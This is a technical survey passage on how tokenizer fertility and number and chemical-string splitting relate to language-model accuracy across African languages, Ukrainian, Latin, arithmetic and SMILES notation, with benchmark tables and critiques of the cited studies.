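The AfriMMLU scores allow a better test because the five subjects use the same languages. A model's total exposure to Yoruba, for example, is the same for a question about arithmetic as for one about inflation. The table shows how many points the average for African languages is below English.

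| Model | Mathematics | Global facts | Geography | Economics | Law | All subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 10.8 | 7.8 | 19.2 | 21.6 | 15.3 | 15.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 12.2 | 8.9 | 34.8 | 35.8 | 22.9 | 22.9 |
| GPT-4o | 15.4 | 20.4 | 33.9 | 38.6 | 23.6 | 26.4 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 19.8 | 18.4 | 45.4 | 53.4 | 35.2 | 34.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16.1 | 21.4 | 49.9 | 56.5 | 29.6 | 34.7 |

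DeepSeek R1 scores lower in the African languages than in English, by 12.2 points in mathematics and 35.8 in economics. Its English scores in the two subjects are almost equal (100% and 99%), so the 23.6-point difference between the gaps comes almost entirely from its scores in the African languages.

Economics questions seem to take more tokens per word than mathematics questions, but a rough check using the published regressions suggests that this explains less than a third of the 23.6 points. A fitted line passes through the average of its points, so the average fertility for a subject is the intercept minus the average accuracy, divided by the size of the slope. For DeepSeek R1, that gives (1.045 − 0.878)/0.066 = 2.5 tokens per word in mathematics and (0.888 − 0.632)/0.088 = 2.9 in economics, a difference of about 0.4. At R1's slope for economics, 8.8 points per token, that difference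 would account for about 3 of the 23.6 points. At the steepest slope in the study, it would account for about 7, and those slopes already exaggerate the effect of splitting.

The estimate is rough because the published statistics imply 17 points per line, one more than the number of African languages. If the extra point is English, the difference in fertility shrinks to about a quarter of a token, which weakens the explanation further.

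A difference of this size between kinds of text is normal. Ovcharov ran six tokenizers on Ukrainian news and Ukrainian Wikipedia articles, and each needed 0.34 to 0.39 more tokens per word for Wikipedia, or 10% to 17% more. The tokenizers ranked the same on both, and he concludes that a single measurement on any representative text is enough. That is true for choosing the tokenizer that needs the fewest tokens for Ukrainian, but an auditor comparing two subjects on one model needs the actual number of tokens per word, which changes with the text. Ovcharov also lists biomedical text among the kinds he did not test, and chemistry may well differ from news by more than Wikipedia does.

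Some other property of the subjects must therefore produce most of the difference. One plausible explanation is that arithmetic carries over from English, because the numerals and the procedure are the same in every language, while economics depends on terms that seldom appear in a model's Yoruba or Zulu training data. A simpler explanation for the small gaps in global facts is that the models score only 65% to 75% on those questions in English, so their accuracy has less room to fall. The slopes are also flattest there, averaging 3.6 points per token against 13.5 in economics. If splitting lowered accuracy by a fixed amount per token, slopes for the same languages and tokenizers shouldn't differ almost fourfold between subjects.

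### One language, many models

Another way to test this is to hold the language fixed and compare models whose tokenizers split it differently. Ovcharov (2026), in *Tokenizer Fertility and Zero-Shot Performance of Foundation Models on Ukrainian Legal Text*, gave seven models 273 Ukrainian court decisions and asked for the outcome of each case, such as granted or denied. Llama 4 Maverick has the lowest fertility on these texts, 2.43 tokens per word, and came fifth with 91.2% accuracy. Qwen3 235B needs 3.89 tokens per word, 60% more, and came second with 93.8%. Qwen3 32B has almost the same fertility, 3.90, and came last with 86.8%. Across the seven models, the rank correlation between fertility and accuracy is about 0.1, which is negligible.

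The task is not very sensitive. A program that answered "granted" every time would score 84%, and most of the models' confidence intervals overlap. The top model, Nvidia's Nemotron Super 3, had also served as tiebreaker for disputed reference answers, which may have raised its score.

On a harder test of 347 questions about Ukrainian grammar and spelling, Ovcharov found a rank correlation of −0.43 across the same seven models. The correlation is negative, as expected, but with seven models one this strong would arise by chance about a third of the time. It also depends on a fertility of 2.85 for Amazon's Nova Pro, whereas the figure in the court-decision study is 3.61. Using 3.61 weakens the correlation to −0.32.

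A comparison in Latin covers more models. McCarthy (2026), in *LAMB*, tested 15 encoders, which use 12 different tokenizers, on tasks such as labelling parts of speech and finding names. Encoders are models that analyse text instead of writing it. Lower fertility went with higher scores, and the correlations were strong: −0.94 for parts of speech, −0.93 for grammatical features, −0.80 for names and −0.78 for guessing a hidden word from its context.

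LAMB, McCarthy's own model, is an exception to this pattern. It has the highest fertility of the five models built for Latin, yet it came first on 16 of the 17 subtasks. The table lists these five models, and its third column gives the F1 score for finding names, which combines how many of the names the model finds with how many of its finds are correct.

| Model | Tokens per word | Finding names (F1) | Hidden words guessed |
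|---|---|---|---|
| LaBERTa | 1.22 | 76.4 | 25.5% |
| PhilBERTa | 1.30 | 76.8 | 28.6% |
| LatinBERT | 1.33 | 82.6 | 29.6% |
| CommaLat | 1.43 | 78.0 | 32.8% |
| LAMB | 1.61 | 84.2 | 42.2% |

Among the Latin models, higher fertility goes with higher scores on these two tasks, without exception on the hidden-word task. The strong negative correlation across all 12 tokenizers comes from differences between groups. Tokenizers built for English need 2.2 to 2.5 tokens per Latin word, and their models were trained on little Latin. Multilingual tokenizers need 1.8 to 2.0, and their models were trained on some Latin. Latin tokenizers need 1.2 to 1.6, and their models were trained mostly on Latin. This is the same confounding as in AfriMMLU, but within one language. McCarthy interprets high fertility as a warning sign that a model's training text differed from the test text, and doubts that it causes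 the low scores.

LAMB might score even higher with a better tokenizer, since advantages other than its fertility could explain its success. It trained on more than 74 billion tokens of Latin, compared with 643 million in LatinBERT's corpus, and uses a newer architecture. The comparison does show that fertility alone is not enough to predict which model will do better. For a similar reason, *TabiBERT* (2025), which introduces a Turkish encoder, uses fertility only to measure efficiency. It cites an earlier warning that fertility does not always predict performance.

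### Three models that differ only in tokenizer

None of these comparisons changes only the tokenizer. Regmi and colleagues did change only the tokenizer, using three small models of 268 million parameters with the same architecture, optimizer settings and random seed. Two of the models use the letters-only pattern that cuts Nepali at its vowel signs, and one uses the corrected pattern. The last two columns give bits per byte on text the models had not seen, where lower is better.

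| Pattern | Training tokens | Nepali | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters only | 4.00 billion | 0.4080 | 1.1706 |
| Letters and marks | 4.00 billion | 0.3899 | 1.1490 |
| Letters only, trained longer | 6.36 billion | 0.3925 | 1.1342 |

For the same number of training tokens, the corrected pattern gives 4.43% fewer bits per byte on Nepali. But its tokens are longer, so the model using it also trained on more text. Regmi and colleagues therefore trained a model with the faulty pattern until it had covered the same text, which took 1.59 times as many tokens and 1.59 times the computation. This lowered its bits per byte from 0.4080 to 0.3925, about 86% of the improvement from the corrected pattern (0.0155 of 0.0181).

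The corrected pattern's remaining lead on Nepali is 0.65%. English serves as a check because both patterns split it identically. The model with extra computation did 1.31% better on English, as expected, but worse on Nepali, and Regmi and colleagues base their case on this reversal. However, they trained each model only once and acknowledge that a 0.65% lead is too small to distinguish from random variation between training runs. They also measured how well the models predict text, not how well they answer questions. TokSuite, a larger set of models built on the same principle, adds tests of accuracy.

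The experiment also makes it harder to separate the effects of splitting from those of scarce text. Developers usually set a training budget in tokens. If Nepali takes three times as many tokens per word, the same number of tokens covers a third as much Nepali text. High fertility can therefore be a cause of scarce data as well as a symptom. An auditor who compares two languages by their training tokens will miss this shortage, which appears only when the text is counted in bytes or words.

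### Reasoning models

The AfriMMLU comparison included two reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. These two had the smallest gaps between English and the African languages. The gap was 15.0 points for o1-preview and 22.9 for DeepSeek R1, compared with 25.4 to 40.4 for the other nine models.

The most useful pair is DeepSeek R1 and V3. DeepSeek built R1 from V3's base model and kept the tokenizer, so both models split a question into essentially the same tokens. V3 averages 54.0% in the African languages and R1 67.1%, while their English scores are almost the same (88.4% and 90.0%). The gap between English and the African languages is therefore a third smaller for R1, and at least that third can't be a fixed effect of the tokenizer. The tokenizer may still cause that part of the gap in a way that a model can overcome when it can write more before answering,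 for example by translating the question into English first.

Part of the reasoning models' advantage comes from the test's format. Lundin and colleagues told every model to reply with only the letter of the answer. An ordinary model then has to do arithmetic without writing out any steps, while a reasoning model works through the problem before replying. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered only 63% of the elementary mathematics questions correctly in English, against 70% in French, so the format probably hurt it. For the same reason it has the smallest mathematics gap of all the models, 4.0 points, since a gap can be small because a model does badly in both languages.

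### Models of 2026

The gap persists in better models. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 5 had both the highest English score (0.489) and the largest drop in other languages (0.101). The drop was generally larger for languages with fewer digital resources. On *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), which tests knowledge needed for teaching children to read, frontier models mostly score above 90%, and the difference between English and Kiswahili is larger for smaller models. An auditor who tests a small model should therefore expect a larger language gap than published results for frontier models suggest.

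Scores differ more between languages in translation. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) measures how much of a text's quality survives when a model translates it through a sequence of languages and back. Gemini 3 Flash, without reasoning, averaged 91.0 on sequences of high-resource languages, 89.9 on medium-resource ones and 75.4 on low-resource ones from Africa and South America. The next best model on the low-resource sequences, Qwen3.5-397B, scored only 43.7 even with reasoning. The medium-resource group includes South and Southeast Asian languages, many of which use scripts that tokenizers split finely, yet Gemini scored only 1.1 points lower on this group than on the high-resource one. Scores were much lower for the African and South American languages, although many languages from those regions use the Latin alphabet. This pattern is more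 consistent with a shortage of text than with a difficulty with scripts, but the low-resource languages may also have high fertility.

A model may also fail on a question in Yoruba because it has not learned the fact in any language. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with 100 questions on demographic and health statistics. Speakers of four Nigerian languages wrote the questions and translated them into English, and the same questions exist for the United Kingdom and the United States. The table gives the percentage of correct answers about Nigeria.

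| Model | English | Nigerian Pidgin | Hausa | Igbo | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 28 | 26 | 29 | 31 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28 | 26 | 21 | 25 | 24 |
| Grok 4.6 | 29 | 23 | 25 | 25 | 19 |
| Qwen3 235B | 18 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 17 | 14 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 15 | 17 | 13 | 9 | 5 |

With 100 questions per score, differences of a few points mean little, and Claude Opus 5 graded all the answers, including its own. Still, the first three models lose between 14% and 35% of their English accuracy in Yoruba, and the other three lose between 67% and 88%. The first three score between 66% and 79% on the British and American questions in English, so knowing the country's statistics affects their accuracy far more than the language of the question does. When Afolabi and colleagues kept the question in a Nigerian language but asked for the answer in English, average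 accuracy changed by less than 2 points, so having to write the answer in a Nigerian language was not what lowered accuracy.

Averaged over all eight models in the study, including two small Nigerian-adapted ones, moving from English to Yoruba lowers scores by 9 points on the Nigerian questions and by 22 to 24 points on the British and American ones. The smaller drop on the Nigerian questions understates the effect of language, because scores on them are already low in English. An auditor can therefore see a language gap most easily on questions that the model can answer in English.

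Nigerian Pidgin shows how hard it is to tell whether tokens or data cause that loss. It has the fewest Wikipedia articles of the five languages, about 1,600, yet the models' loss is smallest on it. Afolabi and colleagues attribute this to its closeness to English. But words that resemble English words can also reuse English tokens, so Pidgin's fertility is probably low too, which could also explain the small loss.

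They also asked their best-performing frontier model questions in English about all 54 African countries. It correctly answered 98% of the politics questions, 96% of the culture questions and 26% of the statistics questions, so accuracy varied by about 70 points between subjects within a single language.

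## How numbers are split and what that does to arithmetic

Numbers allow a cleaner test of tokenization than languages do. A sum has the same answer however the tokenizer splits its digits, so an experimenter can change the split and keep the language, the required knowledge and even the model the same. Differences in training text, which make the results for Yoruba and Ukrainian hard to interpret, then matter much less.

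### One digit per token, or three

Plain byte-pair encoding treats digits like letters, so it splits numbers haphazardly. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) shows that GPT-3's tokenizer has a single token for some three-digit strings but not others, with little pattern beyond a preference for multiples of ten. Two numbers of the same length can therefore split in different places.

Most developers have since adopted a fixed rule for splitting numbers. Some make every digit its own token. Others split long numbers into groups of three digits, starting from the left, and have a separate token for every string of one, two or three digits. The table combines Singh and Strouse's list of models with information from *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, 2026) and *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (Baeumel,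 van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026).

| Scheme | Model families |
|---|---|
| One token per digit | PaLM, Llama 1 and 2, Mistral, Gemma 1 to 3, Qwen up to Qwen3, Phi-3 |
| Groups of several digits, usually up to three | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, gpt-oss, Llama 3, DeepSeek-R1, Phi-4, OLMo 2 |
| Irregular (plain byte-pair encoding) | GPT-3, GPT-J, Gopher, Chinchilla, Claude 2.1, the first OLMo |

DeepSeek's V4 models still use R1's vocabulary, so both fixed rules are still in use. If a closed model comes with a token-counting service, an auditor can find the group size by counting the tokens in numbers of one to nine digits. The count rises with every digit if the tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, and with every third digit if it splits them into groups of three. The count does not show whether the groups start from the left or the right, because both directions give the same number of tokens.

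With three-digit groups, a nine-digit number takes three tokens instead of nine, so the same training budget covers more numerical text. But the groups in different numbers may not line up by place value.

### Which digits line up

Consider 12345 + 98765 = 111110 under both directions of grouping.

| Number | Grouped from the left | Its first group counts | Grouped from the right | Its first group counts |
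|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12345 | 123, 45 | hundreds | 12, 345 | thousands |
| 98765 | 987, 65 | hundreds | 98, 765 | thousands |
| 111110 | 111, 110 | thousands | 111, 110 | thousands |

When digits are grouped from the right, 12345 + 98765 can be added one group at a time. The last groups give 345 + 765 = 1110, so the model writes 110 and carries 1. The first groups then give 12 + 98 + 1 = 111, which makes the total 111110.

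When digits are grouped from the left, the last groups give 45 + 65 = 110, which leaves 10 and carries 1 into the hundreds. The first groups then give 123 + 987 + 1 = 1111 hundreds, so the sum is 111110. The answer's first token holds only three digits, 111, so the model must form the second token, 110, from the last digit of 1111 and the 10 left by the last groups.

Grouping the digits of an *n*-digit number into threes from the left puts boundaries at 10^(*n*−3), 10^(*n*−6) and so on. The boundaries of two numbers match only if their lengths are equal or differ by a multiple of three, so an answer one digit longer than the addends never lines up with them. Grouping from the right puts the boundaries at 10³, 10⁶ and so on in every number. Single-digit tokens also avoid this misalignment, but the model still writes the leading digit before the digits whose carries may change it.

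### The comma experiment

Singh and Strouse tested the effect of grouping digits from the left or from the right on the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now of historical interest. OpenAI's interface accepted only text, so they could not retokenize the numbers by feeding in right-aligned groups directly as tokens. Instead they used a notation swap, which puts the same question in another written form, by adding commas to the numbers. The tokenizer always makes a comma a separate token, so 8,302,080 splits into 8, 302 and 080 with commas between them, while 8302080 splits into 830, 208 and 0.

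Each prompt contained eight solved examples and then a new sum of two numbers with seven to nine digits. The accuracies across 90 problems were as follows.

| Model | Without commas | With commas |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (March 2023) | 75.6% | 97.8% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 84.4% | 98.9% |

Singh and Strouse replaced the commas with spaces, full stops, dollar signs and hash signs to check whether commas help only because they are familiar in large numbers. GPT-3.5 did about as well with 8#302#080 as with 8,302,080. Separators also add tokens, which give the model more computation before it answers. To test whether this explained the gain, they tried prompts of the same length with separators at the left-to-right boundaries, and plain sums padded with spaces. Neither brought accuracy up to the right-to-left level. The misplaced separators often lowered it, and GPT-3.5 sometimes added zeros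 to the end of a number.

They then tested GPT-3.5 on a larger set of 1,300 problems, with 100 for each possible combination of lengths. When the numbers were written without commas, the model solved 94% of the 900 problems whose answer was as long as the longer addend, but only 8.25% of the 400 in which a final carry made the answer longer than either addend. With commas, it missed only 25 of the 1,300.

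Misalignment between the two addends lowers accuracy far less. In 600 of the 900 easier problems, the addends differ in length by one or two digits, so their digit groups do not line up with each other. The model made 56 errors on the 900 problems, and even if all of them were among these 600, its accuracy there would be 91%. It failed when the answer's groups lined up with those of neither addend. The number of carries had no clear relation to accuracy, although more carries make a sum harder for a person.

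These figures also explain the size of the first result. If the addends were random numbers of their length, about 23% of the original 90 problems should have had an answer longer than both addends. With 8.25% accuracy on those problems and 94% on the rest, overall accuracy would be 74%, close to the 75.6% that GPT-3.5 scored. The average effect therefore depends heavily on the mix of problems, and an auditor whose test problems rarely have answers longer than both addends could miss it entirely.

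In 365 of the model's 367 wrong answers to the 400 hard problems, the first three digits are right and the fourth is wrong, by an amount that follows almost no pattern. This may be because the final carry pushes the fourth digit out of the first group and into the next token, as in the worked example. Singh and Strouse attribute the failure to misalignment but do not identify the exact mechanism. Most of the model's remaining errors, with or without commas, are off by one in the last digit of a token, where a carry has to cross from one token to the next.

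GPT-3.5 could also regroup the digits itself. When the solved examples showed it how to rewrite a plain sum with commas before answering, it was nearly as accurate as on sums that already had commas. Adding commas only to the answer helped less, so grouping the addends the same way also mattered.

The effect was just as strong in the GPT-3.5 versions of June and November 2023. It shrank in the June version of GPT-4 and grew again in GPT-4 Turbo, which Singh and Strouse presume is a smaller model. They conclude that larger models are better at overcoming an unhelpful split.

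### Newer models, reasoning and calculators

The best models can now add long numbers with little trouble. *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (Kreitner, Hager and colleagues, 2026) tested eight frontier models from 2025, including versions of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, on nine kinds of task with numbers of up to 15 significant digits. Almost all the models sorted and compared numbers perfectly. They also did very well on addition and averages, even with little or no reasoning.

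Multiplication, division, powers and standard deviations were much harder. Kreitner and colleagues score these tasks by roughly what fraction of 15 digits is right before the first error. For a correct answer *y* and a model's answer *ŷ*,

$$\text{score} = \min\left(1, \frac{-\log_{10} e}{15}\right), \qquad e = \frac{|\hat{y} - y|}{|\hat{y}| + |y|}$$

For example, answering 1,002,000 when the correct result is 1,000,000 gives *e* ≈ 0.001 and a score of 3/15 = 0.2. Without reasoning, no model scored above 0.6 on the four hard tasks, which corresponds to about nine correct digits. Reasoning raised the scores considerably, but a single calculation then took between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens. Kreitner and colleagues told the models not to use calculators but could not verify that the closed models complied, so they treat those models' scores as upper bounds.

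It is unclear how much of this extra output comes from tokenization. Splitting numbers into several tokens makes every written step longer, but long multiplication takes many steps under any scheme. Kreitner and colleagues did not vary how digits were grouped in the frontier models, so their results cannot separate these two causes. The results also don't show whether commas would still help a current model multiply when it has to answer without writing out steps.

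Reasoning can make up for a poor split because the model can first rewrite the numbers in a more convenient form, much as GPT-3.5 did when it repeated a sum with commas. The split then makes the response longer instead of less accurate. Accuracy can still fall if the auditor asks for the answer alone or sets the output limit too low, such as 4,000 tokens for a division that takes the model 20,000.

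A model with a calculator no longer has to do the arithmetic, but it still has to read the numbers, choose the right operation and copy every digit correctly. If it drops a digit, the result will be wrong even though the calculator worked correctly. Kreitner and colleagues list this step as a source of errors but do not measure how often it fails. The reasoning and tools a model is allowed to use affect its score more on a chemistry test full of molar masses and concentrations than on a biology test with few calculations. An auditor should therefore allow the same reasoning and tools on both tests and report them.

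### Input tokens and output tokens

Singh and Strouse changed how numbers were split in models that were already trained, while Baeumel and colleagues study how the split affects training. They argue that researchers wrongly treat tokenization as only an input issue. A model learns by predicting the next token, so the size of its output tokens determines how much of an answer it must predict in one step. To answer 347 + 231 with digit tokens, it chooses among ten digits three times, and training corrects each choice separately. With a single token for 578, it chooses once among 1,000 numbers and gets no credit for having two of the three digits right. A random guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being correct either way, but the digit-level model gets more precise feedback.

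To separate the effect of how the answer is split from the effect of how the addends are split, they trained 720 small models, each with about 3.4 million parameters, on sums of numbers below 1,000. They varied the two splits independently, which gives four conditions. In the main experiment they reversed the digits to put the units first, so the model works out each carry before it needs it. They then repeated the experiment with the digits in normal order. The table gives the average accuracy in each condition for the best five models with units first and the best four in normal order.

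| Addends | Answer | Units first | Normal order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Digits | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Digits | Whole number | 0.989 | 0.957 |
| Whole numbers | Digits | 0.986 | 1.000 |
| Whole numbers | Whole number | 0.853 | 0.899 |

Baeumel and colleagues claim that models with the same output scheme perform alike, largely regardless of how the input is split. The units-first results do not fit this well. With digit answers, accuracy is 1.000 for digit addends and 0.986 for whole-number addends. With whole-number answers, it is 0.989 and 0.853. Switching the answer from digits to whole numbers lowers accuracy by 7.2 points on average, and switching the addends the same way lowers it by 7.5. These averages hide an interaction, since making both changes lowers accuracy by almost 15 points but making only one lowers it by less than 2.

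The claim rests mainly on stronger evidence, the training curves across ten random seeds, where models with whole-number answers learned less reliably whatever their input. Averages over the best few models hide that difference. The 0.853 may also be too low. Three of the five models behind it have exactly the same training settings, seed and stopping point as three of the five best digit-level models, which would be unlikely if the best of each group had been selected independently. In normal order, which is how deployed models write numbers, the accuracy ranking does follow the output scheme, but the input still changes accuracy by almost 6 points when the answer is a whole number.

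They also used probes, simple classifiers that try to read a piece of information from a model's internal activity. In models that write one digit at a time, probes at the equals sign, before the model had written any of the answer, could read only its first digit. Their accuracy on the other digits was close to the 10% expected from guessing. In models that write the whole number as a single token, probes could read all three digits by the last layer, though the units digit was less clear when each addend was also a single token. As predicted, which digits the probes could read depended on how the model writes its answer.

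In normal digit order, a model that writes the hundreds first must already have computed whether the later digits produce a carry. Probe accuracy for the second digit rose from 0.11 to 0.29 in models whose addends were split into digits, and from 0.12 to 0.69 in models whose addends were kept whole. The way the addends are split therefore affects what these models represent, even when they write the answer in the same way.

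The evidence shows that output tokens matter in training, but input tokens may matter too, since regrouping the answer alone did not restore GPT-3.5's accuracy in the comma experiment. Baeumel and colleagues acknowledge that results from tiny models adding three-digit numbers don't show how large the effect is in practice.

Their survey is more directly relevant to auditors who rely on published comparisons. They collected 120 papers on numerical reasoning from four major language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025 and checked whether each mentioned how its models tokenize numbers.

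| What the paper does | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions number tokenization | 11 | 9% |
| Compares single-digit with multi-digit models without mentioning it | 83 | 69% |
| Tests only one type of model and does not mention it | 20 | 17% |
| Uses a model whose tokenizer is unknown and does not mention it | 6 | 5% |

The 83 papers may still be right. Baeumel and colleagues say that the effect could be anywhere from negligible to decisive, and that readers can't tell which because the papers omit the information. Their own classification is coarse, since it puts GPT-2's irregular number tokens in the same class as Llama 3's regular groups. Still, an auditor faces the same problem when choosing a comparison model, a second model that nobody suspects of suppression. If one model splits numbers into single digits and the other into groups of digits, part of any difference in arithmetic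 accuracy may come from the tokenizers.

### What models learn about numbers

How a tokenizer splits numbers may also affect how a model represents them internally. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined the vectors that models use for the number tokens from 0 to 999. In many models, a linear classifier can recover from a number's vector its remainder after division by 2 (whether it is even) or by 10 (its last digit).

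Fu and colleagues trained models of about 300 million parameters on nothing but addition. When the numbers had up to nine digits and spanned several tokens, the classifier could read remainders for 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly. When every addend and answer fitted into one token, it did hardly better than chance, and the patterns in the vectors changed with the random seed and the training algorithm. Their explanation is that each token of a longer answer is itself a remainder:

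$$c_i = (a_i + b_i + \gamma_i) \bmod 1000$$

Here *a* and *b* are matching groups of the addends, *c* is the answer's group and *γ* is a carry of 0 or 1. In the earlier example, 345 + 765 = 1110, so the last group of the answer is 110. The formula requires the groups to line up, as they do when digits are grouped from the right. If a task only has sums that fit into one token, they never exceed 999, so the model doesn't need to learn remainders.

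However, the two tasks differ in more than their tokens. There are only about 500,000 different additions with totals up to 999, and the models were trained on each about 1,000 times, so they may have memorized many of them. Models trained on ordinary text learned the same features without being trained specifically on addition. Fu and colleagues could read a number's remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly from released models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters, even when the number spanned several tokens. A lack of these features is therefore unlikely to explain a large model's arithmetic errors.

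### One token for any number

A developer could avoid splitting numbers by giving each one a single token, whatever its length. A vocabulary can't contain an entry for every number, so the model would have to compute the token's vector from the number's value. Kreitner and colleagues compare three ways of doing this.

- xVal multiplies one learned vector by the number. It can represent only a narrow range precisely, because models rescale their vectors internally and so lose information about the vector's length.
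- FoNE represents a number by its position on a set of circles, with one circle for each decimal place.
- BitTokens, their own method, uses the 64 bits with which a computer stores a number: one for the sign, 11 for the scale and 52 for the digits. It also adds the bits of the number's reciprocal to make division easier.

FoNE makes addition easy. If *F*(*x*) is the list of positions on the circles, written as complex numbers, then

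$$F(x + y) = F(x) \odot F(y)$$

where ⊙ multiplies the lists entry by entry. Adding two numbers just adds their angles, with no carrying. Kreitner and colleagues prove that multiplication has no such shortcut, and a model has to recover the digits before it can multiply.

Among small GPT-2-style models trained on text and arithmetic together, those using BitTokens came close to perfect on comparisons, addition, multiplication and division. Models using FoNE learned addition but had difficulty with multiplication, and those using xVal did badly on every task. Among the ordinary schemes, single-digit tokens consistently beat three-digit tokens. This agrees with Baeumel and colleagues' account that smaller output tokens make learning easier.

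BitTokens seems to contradict that account because it writes an entire number in one step. However, its training corrects each of the 64 bits separately, so the model still gets detailed feedback. The detail of the feedback may therefore matter more than the number of tokens. Both ordinary schemes also beat all the single-token methods at averaging several numbers, probably because writing a number in several steps lets the model continue calculating between tokens.

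Dutulescu and colleagues keep each number's digits and put an extra token before them, with a vector computed from the number's value. They trained GPT-2-sized models from scratch on arithmetic with up to seven digits per number, including decimals, fractions and scientific notation. The extra token raised the share of exactly correct answers from 68.7% to 72.4%. Division improved most, from 46.4% to 64.6%, while addition rose only from 66.0% to 68.2%. The baseline already used one token per digit, so splitting numbers into digits does not by itself make a small model good at arithmetic.

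Kreitner and colleagues tested BitTokens only in small models and left open how developers would build them into large ones. For now, an auditor should expect models to use ordinary tokens for single digits or groups of digits.

### Decimals, dates and other digits

After a decimal point, place values count from the left, so left-to-right groups start at the same place in every number, and only the last group can vary in length. A model that compares the digits after the point in 9.11 and 9.9 as whole numbers, 11 and 9, will pick 9.11 as the larger number. Dutulescu and colleagues cite this as a known error of language models. Software version numbers are another possible cause, since 9.11 comes after 9.9 in them. The frontier models that Kreitner and colleagues tested compared numbers, including decimals, almost perfectly, so the error should now be rare in the best models.

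Splitting a date can mix up its parts. A tokenizer that groups digits in threes from the left turns 20240315 into 202, 403 and 15, and the middle token joins the last digit of the year to the month. Hyphens prevent this. In 2024-03-15, the month and day stay in separate tokens and only the year splits. Baeumel and colleagues cite work from 2025 that identifies such fragments as a bottleneck for reasoning about time, but they consider it an open question whether output tokens explain the effect. An auditor whose questions contain dates can ask them in both formats and compare the scores.

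The evidence is thinnest for digits outside the ASCII set, such as the Devanagari digits in १२३४५ (12345). The experiments on commas, frontier models and value tokens all used the digits 0 to 9. Devanagari digits take three bytes each, as Devanagari letters do, so a byte-level tokenizer with no merges for them needs 15 tokens for १२३४५, compared with two for 12345 in groups of three. The model has also probably seen far fewer calculations in Devanagari digits, so a lower score could come from scarce data as well as from how the digits are split. Many Hindi texts already use ASCII digits, so an auditor can substitute them for the Devanagari ones and leave the rest of the question unchanged. If accuracy rises, the Devanagari digits were lowering the score, and the language gap on that test is smaller than it first appeared.

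## How chemical names and SMILES strings are split

Some digits in chemistry are not quantities. In the line notation SMILES, a digit marks where a ring closes, and the surrounding letters and punctuation also have special meanings. Five strings show most of the rules.

| SMILES | Molecule | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| `CCO` | ethanol | Letters are atoms, neighbours share a single bond, and the string omits most hydrogens. |
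| `CC(=O)O` | acetic acid | An equals sign is a double bond, and parentheses enclose a branch. |
| `C1CCCCC1` | cyclohexane | Two atoms followed by the same digit bond to each other, which closes a ring. |
| `Cc1ccccc1` | toluene | Lower-case letters are atoms in an aromatic ring, such as benzene's. |
| `N[C@@H](C)C(=O)O` | L-alanine | Square brackets hold the details of one atom, here its hydrogen and its handedness. |

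The carbon in `[C@@H]` has four different neighbours, which can be arranged around it in two mirror-image ways. Seen from the atom before the bracket, the other three run clockwise for `@@` and anticlockwise for `@`. Brackets also hold charges, isotopes and any element outside a short list of common ones, so gold is written `[Au]`.

Symbols that belong together can be far apart, since a ring in a large molecule may close dozens of characters after it opens. A molecule also has several valid strings, so `OCC` is ethanol too. *What can Large Language Models do in chemistry?* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) lists omitted hydrogens, multiple strings and tokenization as reasons why the models of that time misread SMILES and sometimes miscounted atoms. GPT-4, the best of the five models tested, got at most 8% right when it translated between SMILES, names and formulas, though that score is long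 out of date. Omitted hydrogens and multiple strings would make SMILES hard to read under any tokenizer, so a low score on SMILES questions does not by itself point to tokenization.

### Where Llama 3 cuts three molecules

*The Tokenization Bottleneck* (Kalamkar, Letcher and colleagues, 2025) shows how Llama 3's tokenizer splits several SMILES strings. Spaces separate the tokens in the table below. The minimum is the number of chunks that Llama 3's pre-tokenizer splits the string into. The last column counts one token for each atom (including its brackets), bond symbol, parenthesis and ring digit.

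| Molecule | Llama 3's split | Tokens | Minimum | Atom-level tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glutamic acid | `N [C @@ H ]( CCC (= O ) O ) C (= O ) O` | 16 | 13 | 18 |
| Methyl 4-methylbenzoate | `C OC (= O )c 1 ccc (C ) cc 1` | 11 | 9 | 18 |
| Toluene | `Cc 1 cc ccc 1` | 5 | 4 | 9 |

Many of these tokens cross the boundaries between SMILES symbols. In glutamic acid, the chiral carbon `[C@@H]` is split across four tokens, and the last also contains the parenthesis that opens the side chain. In the second molecule, the token `)c` combines the end of a branch with the first atom of the ring. The first token of toluene contains one carbon outside the ring and one inside it.

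A tokenizer can also split identical groups differently. Glutamic acid has two acid groups, both written `C(=O)O`. In one, the carbon is the last letter of the token `CCC`, while in the other it is a token by itself.

Llama 3 uses fewer tokens for all three molecules than a tokenizer that keeps every atom separate, the kind most specialized chemistry models use. Sequence length is therefore unlikely to be the main problem with SMILES, and an auditor who only counts tokens could miss the misplaced token boundaries.

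The pre-tokenizer causes most of the splitting. Llama 3's pattern puts letters, digits and punctuation in separate chunks, except that one punctuation mark may join the letters after it, which produces `[C` and `)c`. Each chunk needs at least one token, and the actual token counts are only one to three above that minimum. Even training the tokenizer on text full of SMILES, with the same pattern, could have saved at most a fifth of these tokens.

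### Drug names and systematic names

Chemical names consist of parts with fixed meanings, and tokenizers often split those parts too. In *ChEmbed*, Shiraee Kasmaee, Khodadad and colleagues (2025) add 900 chemical tokens to the tokenizer of BERT, a 2018 encoder, and compare the result with the original.

| Name | BERT's tokenizer | Tokens | With the added pieces | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| acetaminophen | ace, tam, ino, ph, en | 5 | acet, amino, phen | 3 |
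| secbutylamine | sec, bu, ty, lam, ine | 5 | sec, butyl, amine | 3 |
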